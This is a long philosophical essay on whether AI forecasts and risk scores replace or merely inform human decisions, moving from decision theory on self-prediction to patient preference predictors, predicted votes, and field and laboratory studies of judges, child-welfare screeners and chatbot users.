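The track-record argument also assumes that the record applies to the case at hand. Dina Babushkina's *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* describes someone deciding whether to adopt an animal she can't see. She will take it home if it is a dog, but it might be a wolf. Her only information is an AI system's estimate, based on a photograph, of the probability that it is a dog. The developers report a high success rate. Unknown to her, the system recognises wolves by the snow behind them, because every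 wolf in its training pictures was standing in snow. It could therefore classify a wolf photographed on grass as a dog.

Babushkina calls such a system an "epistemic plug", which takes over part of a person's reasoning. She argues that responsible people are obliged to evaluate their reasons for acting, including whether the output gives them a reason to believe anything. Few users could check a neural network themselves, but they could ask whether the developers had tested it on photographs like this one. If nobody knew, the high success rate would be a poor reason to bring the animal home.

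### The substitution argument

People who worry that forecasts displace deliberation seem to have in mind something like this:

1. A precise number arrives before people have thought much about what to do.
2. Once they have the number, they stop looking for other options and considerations.
3. They then answer the question "what should we do?" as if it were "what will happen?"
4. So the forecast has taken the place of deliberation.

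The first premise is often true, but an organisation can make it false. The council could ask its members to write down their own estimates, and what they want from a village school, before they see the 80% figure.

A precise number can also seem better founded than it is. In *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), the economist and columnist Tim Harford discusses estimates of the probability that AI will kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had put it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, thought 10% was "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford also reports that a set of AI forecasters gave less than a 5% chance that AI would kill around a billion people by 2050. That is lower than Hubinger's estimate, even though the event is less extreme and the period is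 longer. A 10% chance of extinction looks the same on the page as a bank's 10% chance that a borrower will default. The bank can check its forecasts against thousands of loans, but nobody can test an estimate of human extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true.

Researchers have tested the second premise, a claim about behaviour, in experiments on "cognitive surrender". Even where it is true, it isn't always a criticism. Lackey quotes Paulina Sliwa's observation that moral advice is useful partly because it ends our reflections. Someone who suspects she is biased might talk herself out of good advice if she kept thinking. The councillors can reasonably stop estimating pupil numbers once they have a reliable forecast, but it would be a mistake to stop looking for alternatives to closure as well, because the forecast gives them no reason to. A worrying forecast could just as easily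 make them look harder.

The third premise matters only when the forecast doesn't settle the decision, as with the two lenders who received the same 14% forecast and reached opposite decisions. One way to detect a forecast standing in for deliberation is to ask whether a person could accept the forecast and reject the decision without contradicting herself. If she could, the forecast can't be the whole reason for the decision.

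Even then, the forecast may have supplied the last fact that someone needed to decide. A councillor who concluded years ago that schools with fewer than 40 pupils teach badly may vote for closure as soon as she sees the 80% forecast. In the meeting she looks just like a colleague who has not deliberated, but the forecast has replaced deliberation only for the colleague. A quick decision is therefore not enough to show that a forecast replaced someone's thinking.

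### What people learn by making forecasts

People who receive a ready-made forecast may lose something by not making it themselves. In his October 2026 column on AI forecasting, Harford argues that the process of forecasting is often valuable, as well as the number it produces. He compares getting a forecast from a machine to having a language model write an essay. However good the essay is, the person who requested it has missed the thinking that goes into drafting it. Scenario planning, in which experts and decision-makers work through possible futures together, is useful partly because it gets them talking. In an earlier column, *Why good forecasters become better people* (2018), Harford suggested that on a contentious issue, people may also find it less confrontational to discuss the future than to argue about the present.

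Harford's main evidence is a study by the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes. As he describes it, they recruited people for a forecasting tournament that lasted months, then randomly assigned some to forecast and others to a control group. One question was whether President Trump would announce in his first 100 days that the United States would leave the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. By the end, the forecasters had more moderate views on a range of policies and were less inclined to assume that the other side was full of extremists.

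This may be because a forecaster who thinks that parliament will reject a deal still has to consider how it might accept it, and because she discovers what she doesn't know. People who try to explain how a flush toilet works usually find that they can't, and people's political views became more moderate when researchers asked them to explain complicated policies such as the US Affordable Care Act. In the study's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), the psychologists place tournaments among several exercises that make people humbler about their beliefs, including having to answer to an audience whose views are hard to guess.

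Good Judgment describes the finding as comparing non-forecasters with participants who "actively engaged" in a two-year tournament. If the comparison left out people who were assigned to forecast but lost interest, open-minded people staying longer could explain some of the difference. Moderate views also aren't always better, as Harford accepts.

More importantly, the study compared making forecasts with not making them. No group received ready-made forecasts, so the study can't show what people lose by reading a forecast instead of making one. Relying on a ready-made forecast takes the benefits of forecasting away from organisations that used to do the work themselves, such as an intelligence agency whose analysts argue over their estimates, but not from a council that would never have spent months forecasting pupil numbers. Harford concludes that we should think carefully before handing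 forecasting over entirely to machines. An agency could keep some of the benefit by having its analysts forecast before they see the machine's answer, though it would lose much of the time saved.

### Predictions as power

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, is concerned with who makes the predictions. In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a podcast about her book of the same name, she argues that predictions sound like descriptions of the world but are often "power plays in disguise". Her main example is a technology executive who announces that everyone will soon use AI for everything. He has AI to sell, and people will buy it if they accept his prediction as fact. She says that when we give power to such prophets, we give up our right to decide what future we want. She also sees democracy as a conversation between citizens, which they abandon if they leave the talking to chatbots.

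In *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, Véliz tells a story about King Louis XI of France and his astrologer. The astrologer had correctly predicted a woman's death, which frightened the king so much that he planned to have the astrologer killed. Before giving the signal, the king asked him how long he had left to live. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, so the king let him live. The prediction worked because the king believed it, whether or not it was accurate.

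Her argument fits the school well. Suppose the 80% forecast assumes that nobody will build new houses in the village. If the council decides where houses go, the forecast is partly a prediction of the council's own decisions. Councillors who treat falling numbers as a fact about the future may not notice that those decisions contribute to the fall. Parents might also move their children because they expect the school to close, which would help the forecast come true.

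Véliz argues that predictions are never facts, because the future doesn't exist yet, and are at most educated guesses. But how often a system's past forecasts came true is a fact, and a system whose 80% forecasts come true about 80% of the time deserves more trust than an executive with something to sell. A probability also openly allows for the other outcome, unlike the claim that "everyone will use AI". Véliz advises asking who benefits if we believe a prediction. That is sensible but not enough, since a company may profit from selling accurate forecasts.

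She accepts predictions about populations, for example in public health, but opposes using them to give or refuse individuals opportunities, or in criminal justice, where she thinks a prediction becomes a verdict. This would be hard to follow as a general rule. A hospital can't decide which patients need to stay without predicting how each will do, and keeping everyone in would harm people too.

### The case for deference

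The doctor has a more direct reason to defer because her mistakes can harm her patients. In the table of 1,000 patients, following her own view in half of the disagreements led to 100 more wrong predictions than following the program. Some of those patients would have gone home when they needed treatment. They could fairly object that the doctor's wish to think for herself wasn't worth the risk to them. In presenting this side of the debate, Lackey quotes John Hardwig, who wrote that rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself".

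In another example from Lackey, someone knows that she is bad at recognising sexism and that her colleague is very good at it. If she weighs his judgment of a remark against her own, she may reach the wrong answer because her weighing is itself sexist. Her independence of mind would then benefit the person who made the remark rather than the person it was aimed at.

Deferring to a forecast on the facts can also leave more time to discuss values. If the doctor doesn't have to estimate the risk herself, she may have time to ask the patient how he feels about another week in hospital, and whether he would accept a higher risk to be at home with his wife. The forecast can't provide those answers. Whether she asks depends partly on her employer, who could use the time saved to give her more patients instead.

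Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that something is lost when judges, doctors and others who already have duties to the people concerned hand certain decisions to AI, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She thinks someone facing life in prison, or losing cover for a treatment that could save them, deserves to have the decision made and communicated by a person who appreciates what it means for their life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. Without it, she argues, we fail to respect the person's dignity and weaken our own capacity to take responsibility. She therefore supports a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases and wants the public to debate which ones.

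Some patients would presumably prefer the more accurate decision, whoever or whatever made it. But Susienka's view allows the doctor to trust the program. She can defer to its estimate that the risk is 6%, then deliberate with the patient about whether that is low enough and tell him the decision herself.

That division is hard to maintain. Susienka gives the example of COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It was meant to inform decisions alongside other evidence, but she writes that in practice it has frequently become a stand-alone tool.

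## Forecasts of what a person would choose

A doctor who accepts a program's estimate of a patient's risk still has to decide whether to send the patient home. But a program could also forecast that decision, which would make it less clear what is left for the doctor to do.

Suppose Nadia has a job offer from a company in another city and two weeks to reply. A program that has analyzed years of her emails estimates a 95% chance that she will accept, and its forecasts of this kind are usually right. The company might wonder why it needs to wait for her reply.

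Accepting a job commits a person to it, but a forecast that she will accept commits nobody. Predicting and deciding also answer different questions, as Hieronymi (2026) explains in *Prediction and Decision*. If you predict that you will lose a match, you rely on evidence, such as your opponent's record. If you decide to lose it, you rely on reasons for losing, such as saving your strength. You expect to lose in both cases, but you have settled what to do only in the second.

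Hieronymi imagines an extreme case in which neuroscientists control your thoughts through a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk. But for you to walk intentionally, they still have to make you decide to walk, because predicting that you will walk is not the same as deciding to.

### Knowing what one will do by deciding it

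Hampshire and Hart (1958) argued in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* that people ordinarily know what they are going to do because they have decided to do it, without needing evidence about themselves. Once Nadia decides to accept the job, she can tell the company without checking how often she has accepted jobs before. If she is still unsure, she needs to think about the job, and more data about her habits won't help much. On Hampshire and Hart's account, someone who is certain of her own future action purely from evidence is treating it as to some degree involuntary, as when she knows she will flinch at a needle.

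*Uncertainty and Control* (Hansson 2017) distinguishes "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from "agentive" uncertainty, which comes from not yet having fully used one's power to decide. The program's remaining 5% uncertainty is epistemic, while Nadia's own is at least partly agentive.

*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) gives the example of a guest house owner who asks a guest whether he wants toast this morning and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. His first answer is an order, which she can put on his bill, and his second is only a forecast. After a week of wrong forecasts, she sarcastically asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it today. The second question now seems to repeat the first, because he would normally answer both by thinking about whether to have toast.

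### The argument that deliberation crowds out prediction

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi made a stronger claim, in Levi's words that "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) separates two versions. In the weak version, someone choosing between options has to regard each of them as a serious possibility. In the strong version, she shouldn't assign a probability to taking any of them while she is choosing.

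Levi's argument for the strong version uses bets. A common way to measure how strongly someone believes something is to find the highest price she would pay for a bet on it. If she would pay up to 45 for a ticket that returns 100 if it rains, her probability of rain is 45%. Now suppose that accepting the job is worth 50 more to Nadia than declining it, and that someone offers her a ticket for 90 that returns 100 if she accepts. She has four options:

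| | Buys the ticket | Doesn't buy it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the job** | 50 + 100 − 90 = 60 | 50 |
| **Declines the job** | −90 | 0 |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Her best option is to accept the job and buy the ticket.
2. The same is true at any price below 100, and at exactly 100 the ticket costs her nothing overall. So she should be willing to pay up to 100.
3. If that price measures her belief, she is certain that she will accept.
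4. By the weak version, declining is then no longer one of her options.
5. The same reasoning applies to every choice. The only options people ever have are therefore the ones that it is rational to take, and principles of rational choice never rule anything out.

Levi thinks principles of choice must sometimes rule something out, so he rejects the assumption that Nadia's betting price measured a probability. He accepts that she could assign probabilities to her options without contradicting herself, but they would be useless to her because she couldn't use them to work out which option is best.

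Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* reconstructs Spohn's simpler version. Suppose Nadia slightly prefers to decline, by 4. A ticket that costs 10 and returns 15 if she accepts would gain her 5, enough to make accepting worthwhile. A ticket that costs 4 and returns 6 would gain her only 2, so she would refuse it. Both tickets offer the same odds, so her willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain and doesn't reveal a probability.

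Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, reaches similar restrictions with a different argument. It starts from a principle against circular choices, which resembles those Russell and others used to avoid logical paradoxes.

### Replies to Levi

Rabinowicz objects to the second step. Nadia may be willing to accept the job and buy the ticket together without being willing to buy the ticket on its own. He compares her to a driver behind a slow vehicle who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but would not accelerate if he doubted he would change lanes. Similarly, if Nadia has any doubt that she will accept the job, she shouldn't pay 100 for a ticket that can return at most 100.

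Levi answers that this doubt does not apply to his example, because she can choose to accept the job and buy the bet together. If she considers the bet separately, as a bet on something outside her control, she is no longer deliberating about the job.

Levi may be right about his example, but Rabinowicz draws a different lesson from it. Offering Nadia the bet gives her a new reason to accept, so the offer changes the probability it was supposed to measure. This is a fault in the method, and Nadia may still have had a probability to measure. In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), James Joyce also argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. He adds that people need beliefs about their own actions to see themselves as free agents, although those beliefs don't help justify what they do.

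Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) argues that Levi's thesis, that you can't assign probabilities to your own options while deliberating, has implausible consequences. Suppose that this morning you think you are 50% likely to order red wine with dinner. On Levi's view, that probability would disappear when you started thinking about the wine list and come back when you had chosen, though you had learned nothing to undermine it. You would also lack probabilities for events that depend on your choice. If you were choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and your wife would worry only if you went to Iraq, you couldn't assign a probability to her worrying. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers could assign probabilities to your choice while you, who know more about it, could not.

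Liu and Price reply that such gaps are ordinary. If Miss Marple was 75% sure that the butler did it and is now weighing new evidence, it would be misleading to report her as 75% sure. In a companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price argue that much of the dispute is about words. Joyce, unlike Levi, counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, but he also thinks that someone who is deliberating may legitimately ignore evidence about what she is likely to do.

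Rabinowicz's position seems the most plausible. Nadia can believe that she will probably accept while she is still deciding, and he points out that this belief could even help her see which options deserve less of her time. But a forecast falls short of a choice even if the thesis is false. Joyce rejects the thesis and still says that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should".

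### Telling someone what she will choose

Even if Levi is right, the thesis applies only to the person choosing, at the time she chooses. He does not object to Nadia's sister predicting Nadia's answer, or to Nadia predicting what she will do next year. Liu and Price imagine a phone assistant that constantly predicts its owner's choices. They argue that the assistant would not be part of the person choosing, because it bears no responsibility for the result.

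They make a similar point with tennis, where a computer system rules on disputed line calls. A second machine that always predicted those rulings correctly would play no part in the umpiring unless the organisers gave its calls authority. So a forecast can replace a person's choice in practice, but only if somebody decides to act on it as if the person had chosen.

Nadia can also learn the forecast, believe it, and still make the decision herself. In one of Hieronymi's examples, a friend who knows you well is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her. You still haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons the way she expects you to. You can come to see them that way without forgetting what she told you. According to Hieronymi, this is possible because an outcome can be certain and still depend on your decision. By contrast, someone with a 30% chance of developing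 an incurable genetic disease faces an uncertain outcome that she can't change by deciding anything.

Forecasts that a person will choose badly are harder to handle. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), Stephen White argues that people should be allowed to use predictions about themselves, but only in limited ways. Hieronymi discusses White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to betray his friend's secret eventually, and tells it now because that will make him popular. His prediction is a poor excuse, because he is using his own weakness to get something he would have gone without had he been loyal. The same prediction could be a good reason if he told the secret now only because he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do far more harm.

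Suppose Nadia hears the 95% forecast, resents it and declines the job. The forecast may still have been accurate for a Nadia who never heard it. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that someone who is deliberating can create evidence about her own action that outweighs all earlier evidence. Nadia's emails were a good guide to what she would do until she decided to decline, when her decision became better evidence.

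It may also be impossible to tell Nadia an accurate forecast. Suppose she declines whenever she hears that her chance of accepting is above 50%, and accepts whenever she hears that it is 50% or less. Whatever figure the program announces will be badly wrong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), a blog post by Amanda Askell, considers the broader claim that a free agent can't always be predicted, even by someone with full information about the agent and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. Nadia's case supports only the narrower claim that she can't always be told an accurate forecast. A friend who knew how contrary she was, and had heard the announcement, could write the correct answer in a sealed envelope.

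A forecast can still be accurate if she resists it less strongly. Suppose her chance of accepting is 0.9 − 0.5 × f, where f is the forecast she hears. Announcing 95% would lower her chance to 42.5%, but announcing 60% would make it 60%. Some accurate forecast always exists if her chance of accepting has no sudden jumps as the forecast changes.

People who always defy forecasts still depend on them, though they may feel independent. If Nadia always does the opposite of what she hears, anyone who knows this can make her accept the job by announcing that she will decline. She would do badly in the test that changes the score and the file separately, because her choice would depend only on the forecast. She shows more independence if she listens to the forecast, thinks about the job and accepts it for her own reasons, even though the program was right.

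### Patients who cannot choose

When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask a relative or another representative, known as a surrogate, what the patient would have wanted. Under this standard, called substituted judgment, the surrogate forecasts a choice that the patient will not make.

Surrogates are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would choose. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to guess. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them.

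These results led to proposals for a "patient preference predictor", a program that would use the known preferences of similar people to estimate what a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same three researchers, reported that even a crude general rule, based on the chance that the patient would recover the ability to think and communicate, matched patients' answers about as often as surrogates did. Both sets of results concern what people say about imagined illnesses, and people may choose differently when they are ill.

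Average accuracy also may not show which patients the mistakes affect. Suppose 80 of 100 similar patients would refuse a treatment that might save their lives, and 20 would want it. A program that knows only this would predict refusal for everyone. It would be right 80% of the time but wrong about all 20 patients who want the treatment. If surrogates are right about 68% of patients in each group, they would be less accurate overall but right about roughly 14 of those 20.

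| | Treated against their wishes | Denied treatment they wanted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Surrogates | about 26 | about 6 | 32 |

The program makes fewer mistakes, but it is wrong about every patient who wanted to be kept alive. If denying treatment to someone who wanted it is more than about twice as bad as treating someone who didn't, the surrogates do better overall. Patients would disagree about that ratio, and their choices about treatment don't show how they would compare the two mistakes.

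Critics also object that such a program uses the wrong kind of evidence. A woman might refuse a ventilator because of her faith, or because she watched her brother die on one. If the program predicts her refusal from her age and postcode, the prediction may be correct but based on facts that did not matter to her.

Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose a version that responds to this objection. They would adapt a language model to material from the individual patient, such as her writing and earlier treatment decisions. They argue that its predictions could be more accurate for that patient and would better reflect her own values and reasons. They also argue that such a system is feasible and desirable, but they don't report a trial of one.

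Personal data would help forecast the choices of a patient whose views are unusual for her age. But people write emails for purposes other than recording their medical wishes, and a healthy woman who jokes that she would rather die than live in a nursing home may not mean it. The illness might also change what she values, as in the transformative choices Villiger describes. And a model could produce convincing reasons in her style that she never held, and her family might find those reasons harder to question than a bare percentage.

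Another objection is that prediction ignores the patient's freedom to choose, since she might have chosen something no one expected. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler (2022), in *Autonomy-based criticisms of the patient preference predictor*, conclude that such objections don't justify rejecting the predictor. Their conclusion seems right for someone who can't choose and left no instructions. Her daughter's guess doesn't exercise her freedom either, and if the program's guess is better, ignoring it makes her less likely to get what she wanted.

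The daughter or the doctor still has to decide what to do with the forecast. Earp and colleagues note that surrogates can agonise over having sole responsibility, and a forecast may relieve them of some of it. But a daughter who said the program had made the decision would be close to bad faith, which Hieronymi, following Sartre, describes as pretending that a prediction has settled a question one is deciding oneself.

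The argument also depends on the patient being unable to choose for herself when the decision has to be made. If she will probably wake tomorrow and the treatment can wait, the doctors should wait and ask her. If she wrote instructions while she was well, or named someone to decide for her, she has already made a relevant choice. If she had asked her doctors to follow a predictor, they would be carrying out her decision by using it.

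### Votes cast by prediction

Some people have proposed something similar for citizens who are able to choose. In a 2018 TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*, the physicist César Hidalgo suggested giving each citizen a software agent that would learn their views and vote on legislation as they would. Citizens don't have time to read every bill, and their representatives often vote in ways they would not.

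*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested whether language models could predict people's choices among policies from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Models trained on some of a participant's choices predicted the others better than a rule that assumed people always back their own side's policies. Adding the models' predictions to the choices of a small sample of participants also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone.

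Predictions of how people would vote are useful for finding out what they think, as a poll does, but using them as votes is riskier. Suppose 100,000 citizens would vote on a bill, 51,000 for it and 49,000 against. A program that gets 5% of each group wrong would record 50,900 votes in favour, and the bill would pass. A second program that gets 6% of supporters and 2% of opponents wrong would make fewer mistakes, about 4,000 instead of 5,000, but it would record only 48,920 votes in favour, and the bill would fail.

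If officials counted a program's predictions instead of holding a vote, they would take away a power that belongs to every citizen, even if every prediction were correct. Until citizens vote, they can listen to the arguments and change their minds. They can also hear how the program expects them to vote and, like Nadia, do something else.

It would be different if citizens chose to use such an agent, saw how it would vote and could easily change its vote. The agent would then work like a standing order. But someone who switched it on years ago and never looked at it again has decided only on a policy, like the finance department that set the bank's cut-off, and not on how to vote on this bill. She might be surprised to learn that her vote had supported it.

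A defender of predicted votes could reply that they would at least represent people who never vote and so have no influence now. This is a serious point for someone who works two jobs and can't get to the polls, though making it easier for her to vote would let her choose for herself. It is weaker for someone who stayed home on purpose, because a predicted vote would override her decision to abstain.

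The patient and the voter differ mainly in whether they can still choose. The voter can speak for herself, but other people have to decide for the patient, and a forecast of what she wants is evidence for them. The two cases also differ in whether someone must decide for a person who can't. Few people would want to cast a predicted vote for a citizen in a coma, and an election can go ahead without her. A patient's doctors can't avoid deciding about treatment, because doing nothing is also a choice about what happens to her.

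## What people do when handed a forecast

A voter who hears a program's prediction of her vote can still vote the other way. Judges, social workers and loan officers can also go against the scores they receive. Researchers have studied whether people do this in courts, child-protection offices and online experiments.

Researchers could tell whether a forecast replaced someone's decision or only informed it by varying the forecast and the other case information separately. Most studies instead compare decisions made with and without a forecast, which shows only whether it shifted decisions on average. An average can hide individual changes. If a risk score leads a judge to release ten defendants she would have detained, and to detain ten she would have released, her detention rate stays the same although 20 decisions have changed.

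### Judges who kept their old habits

In many American courts, judges see a risk score when they decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home. Reformers expected these scores to bring a sharp and lasting fall in detention. In its review of earlier research, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the scores had no effect or a much smaller one than expected, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed them.

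In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and they gradually returned to their old habits. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges overrode the score's recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, which widened the racial gap.

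Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Judges responded to the risk scores but were more lenient towards young offenders than the scores suggested. Young people reoffend more often, so their scores are high, but many people also think youth makes an offender less to blame.

The scores influenced judges' decisions in both states but did not replace them. That does not show that the judges used their discretion well. Leniency towards young defendants can reflect a considered view about blame, which a forecast of reoffending does not measure. Giving Black defendants less benefit from a low score than white defendants is much harder to defend, unless the judges knew something relevant that the score left out.

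A later paper by Albright, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of the forecast from that of the recommendation. Judges set lenient bail more often when the system explicitly recommended it, even among defendants with similar risk. Albright argues that the recommendation reduces the blame judges face if someone they release commits a violent crime, because they can point out that the system advised it. If so, the recommendation influenced judges without giving them new information about the defendant.

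Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received the Public Safety Assessment in randomly chosen cases. Receiving it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. A later analysis found that it did not make them significantly more accurate either, and that following the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judge. The trial has the cleanest design of the court studies, but it covers only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, and another judge might have followed every score.

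Judges may also treat mistaken recommendations differently depending on whether they are too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had made some recommendations wrong. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences, and to discount those that were mistakenly high.

### Call screeners and a faulty score

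De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a case in which the software made mistakes. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which is the highest that either of two models gives to any child in the family. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again.

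If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation. Workers could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database searches had been returning zero for events that had occurred. This gave the models wrong inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low for some families. Most of the errors were small, but some moved a family across the threshold for a mandatory investigation.

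De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. They found that workers were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, although nobody had told them which scores were wrong. This was true even when overriding the software required a supervisor's approval.

Workers departed more often from wrong scores, but they would also have done so if they had ignored every score and relied only on the call. However, screening decisions changed markedly when the county introduced the tool, so workers as a group weren't ignoring it. They seem to have weighed the score with other information, which fits the view that forecasts only narrow the options. They were well placed to do this because they could hear the caller and look up the family's records themselves. A worker who could see a parent's criminal record had a reason to doubt a score calculated with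 that record entered as zero.

The study looked back at decisions made under ordinary conditions, without random assignment, and it can't show that investigating different families left children safer. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020) adds that, after the launch, a larger share of the families workers chose to investigate went on to receive services. This is consistent with better screening, but receiving services also depends on officials' later decisions, so it doesn't directly measure harm to children.

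### A trial that measured harm to children

Grimon and Mills measured harm more directly, in a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They had only minutes for each case and could investigate about 30% of them. For randomly chosen families, the team could also choose to look up a risk score from 1 to 20. The score used past child-welfare records to estimate the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Teams looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

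Grimon and Mills linked the trial's sample of 4,681 to hospital records. Children whose teams had access to the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. The teams did not investigate more families overall, so the improvement must have come largely from choosing different families to investigate.

With access to the tool, teams investigated more of the children who later proved to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more of the children with high scores, so they weren't simply following the scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the family's history summed up in a score, teams spent more of their discussion on things the score left out, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. The gains came mostly in complicated cases and those in which workers had said they were unsure.

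Grimon and Mills suggest that the teams were considering how much difference an investigation would make, while the tool predicted only the level of risk. For example, one family might have a score of 19 but already see a social worker every week, while another has a score of 9 but a violent former partner has just moved back in. A visit to the second family could prevent more harm, despite its lower score.

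The score also seems to have corrected some of the workers' tendencies. In the control group, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar risk factors. Teams with the tool investigated Black children with low scores much less often, without a detectable increase in harm. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so the study could have missed a moderate increase. The gaps in harm between richer and poorer children, and between ethnic groups, roughly halved, but neither change was statistically significant by the usual standards.

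Grimon and Mills's study is the best field evidence that a forecast can improve a human decision without replacing it. Its weakest part is the comparison with full automation. The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have done, and their conclusion that workers with the tool would have done better depends on those estimates. The conditions also favoured the tool, which gave one simple number to people who had other information, met in groups and had full authority to disagree.

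### When a score changes what people value

The child-protection teams seem to have kept their own aims, but Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people don't always do so. In an online experiment, they asked members of the public to make decisions like those of government officials, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Showing some participants a risk score made their estimates of risk more accurate, but it also led them to give risk more weight relative to other aims.

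A risk score can change a participant's decision by changing how she weighs the risk, even if her estimate of the risk stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of being arrested again if released. She would detain only people whose risk is above 30%, because a defendant who is jailed could lose his job and home, so she releases him. Now suppose she sees a score of 20%, the same as her own estimate, but seeing it also makes her more worried about risk in general, and she starts to detain anyone above 15%. She now detains him.

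Researchers have to ask participants for an estimate of the risk as well as a decision to tell whether a forecast changed their beliefs or their values. If they record only the decisions, the two changes look the same.

One explanation is that a number draws attention to what it measures. The defendant's risk of arrest is given as a figure, but nobody has calculated the harm to his children if he loses his job. Officials may also take a risk score as a sign of what their employer cares about. Members of the public deciding imaginary cases may also be easier to influence than judges, who have had years to settle how much risk they will accept.

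The finding weakens the narrowing view's premise that a person supplies the valuation, because a valuation that changes when the forecast appears is not fully independent of the machine. The premise can still be literally true in Green and Chen's experiment, since no one told participants how much weight to give to risk.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Courts and child-welfare agencies use scores that predict a few fixed outcomes. A chatbot will answer almost any question and explain its answer, which might make the answer harder to resist. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny.

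The experiments used seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first study, 359 people attempted such puzzles in a laboratory. A third of them worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

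| | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, with the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, with the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Participants with access to the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

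The chatbot probably changed fewer answers than the 79.8% figure suggests. Of every 100 puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, participants consulted it on about 53 and followed it on about 42. But they got only about 14 more of the 100 wrong than people without a chatbot did. The wrong answers were the tempting ones, which many people would have given anyway. So participants would probably have been wrong without the chatbot in roughly two-thirds of the cases in which they followed its wrong answer.

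In the second study, participants who had only 30 seconds for each puzzle solved fewer, but whether the chatbot was right affected their accuracy just as much. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, but 64.2% of those they had to solve without it.

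People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoyed thinking hard, were more likely to resist them.

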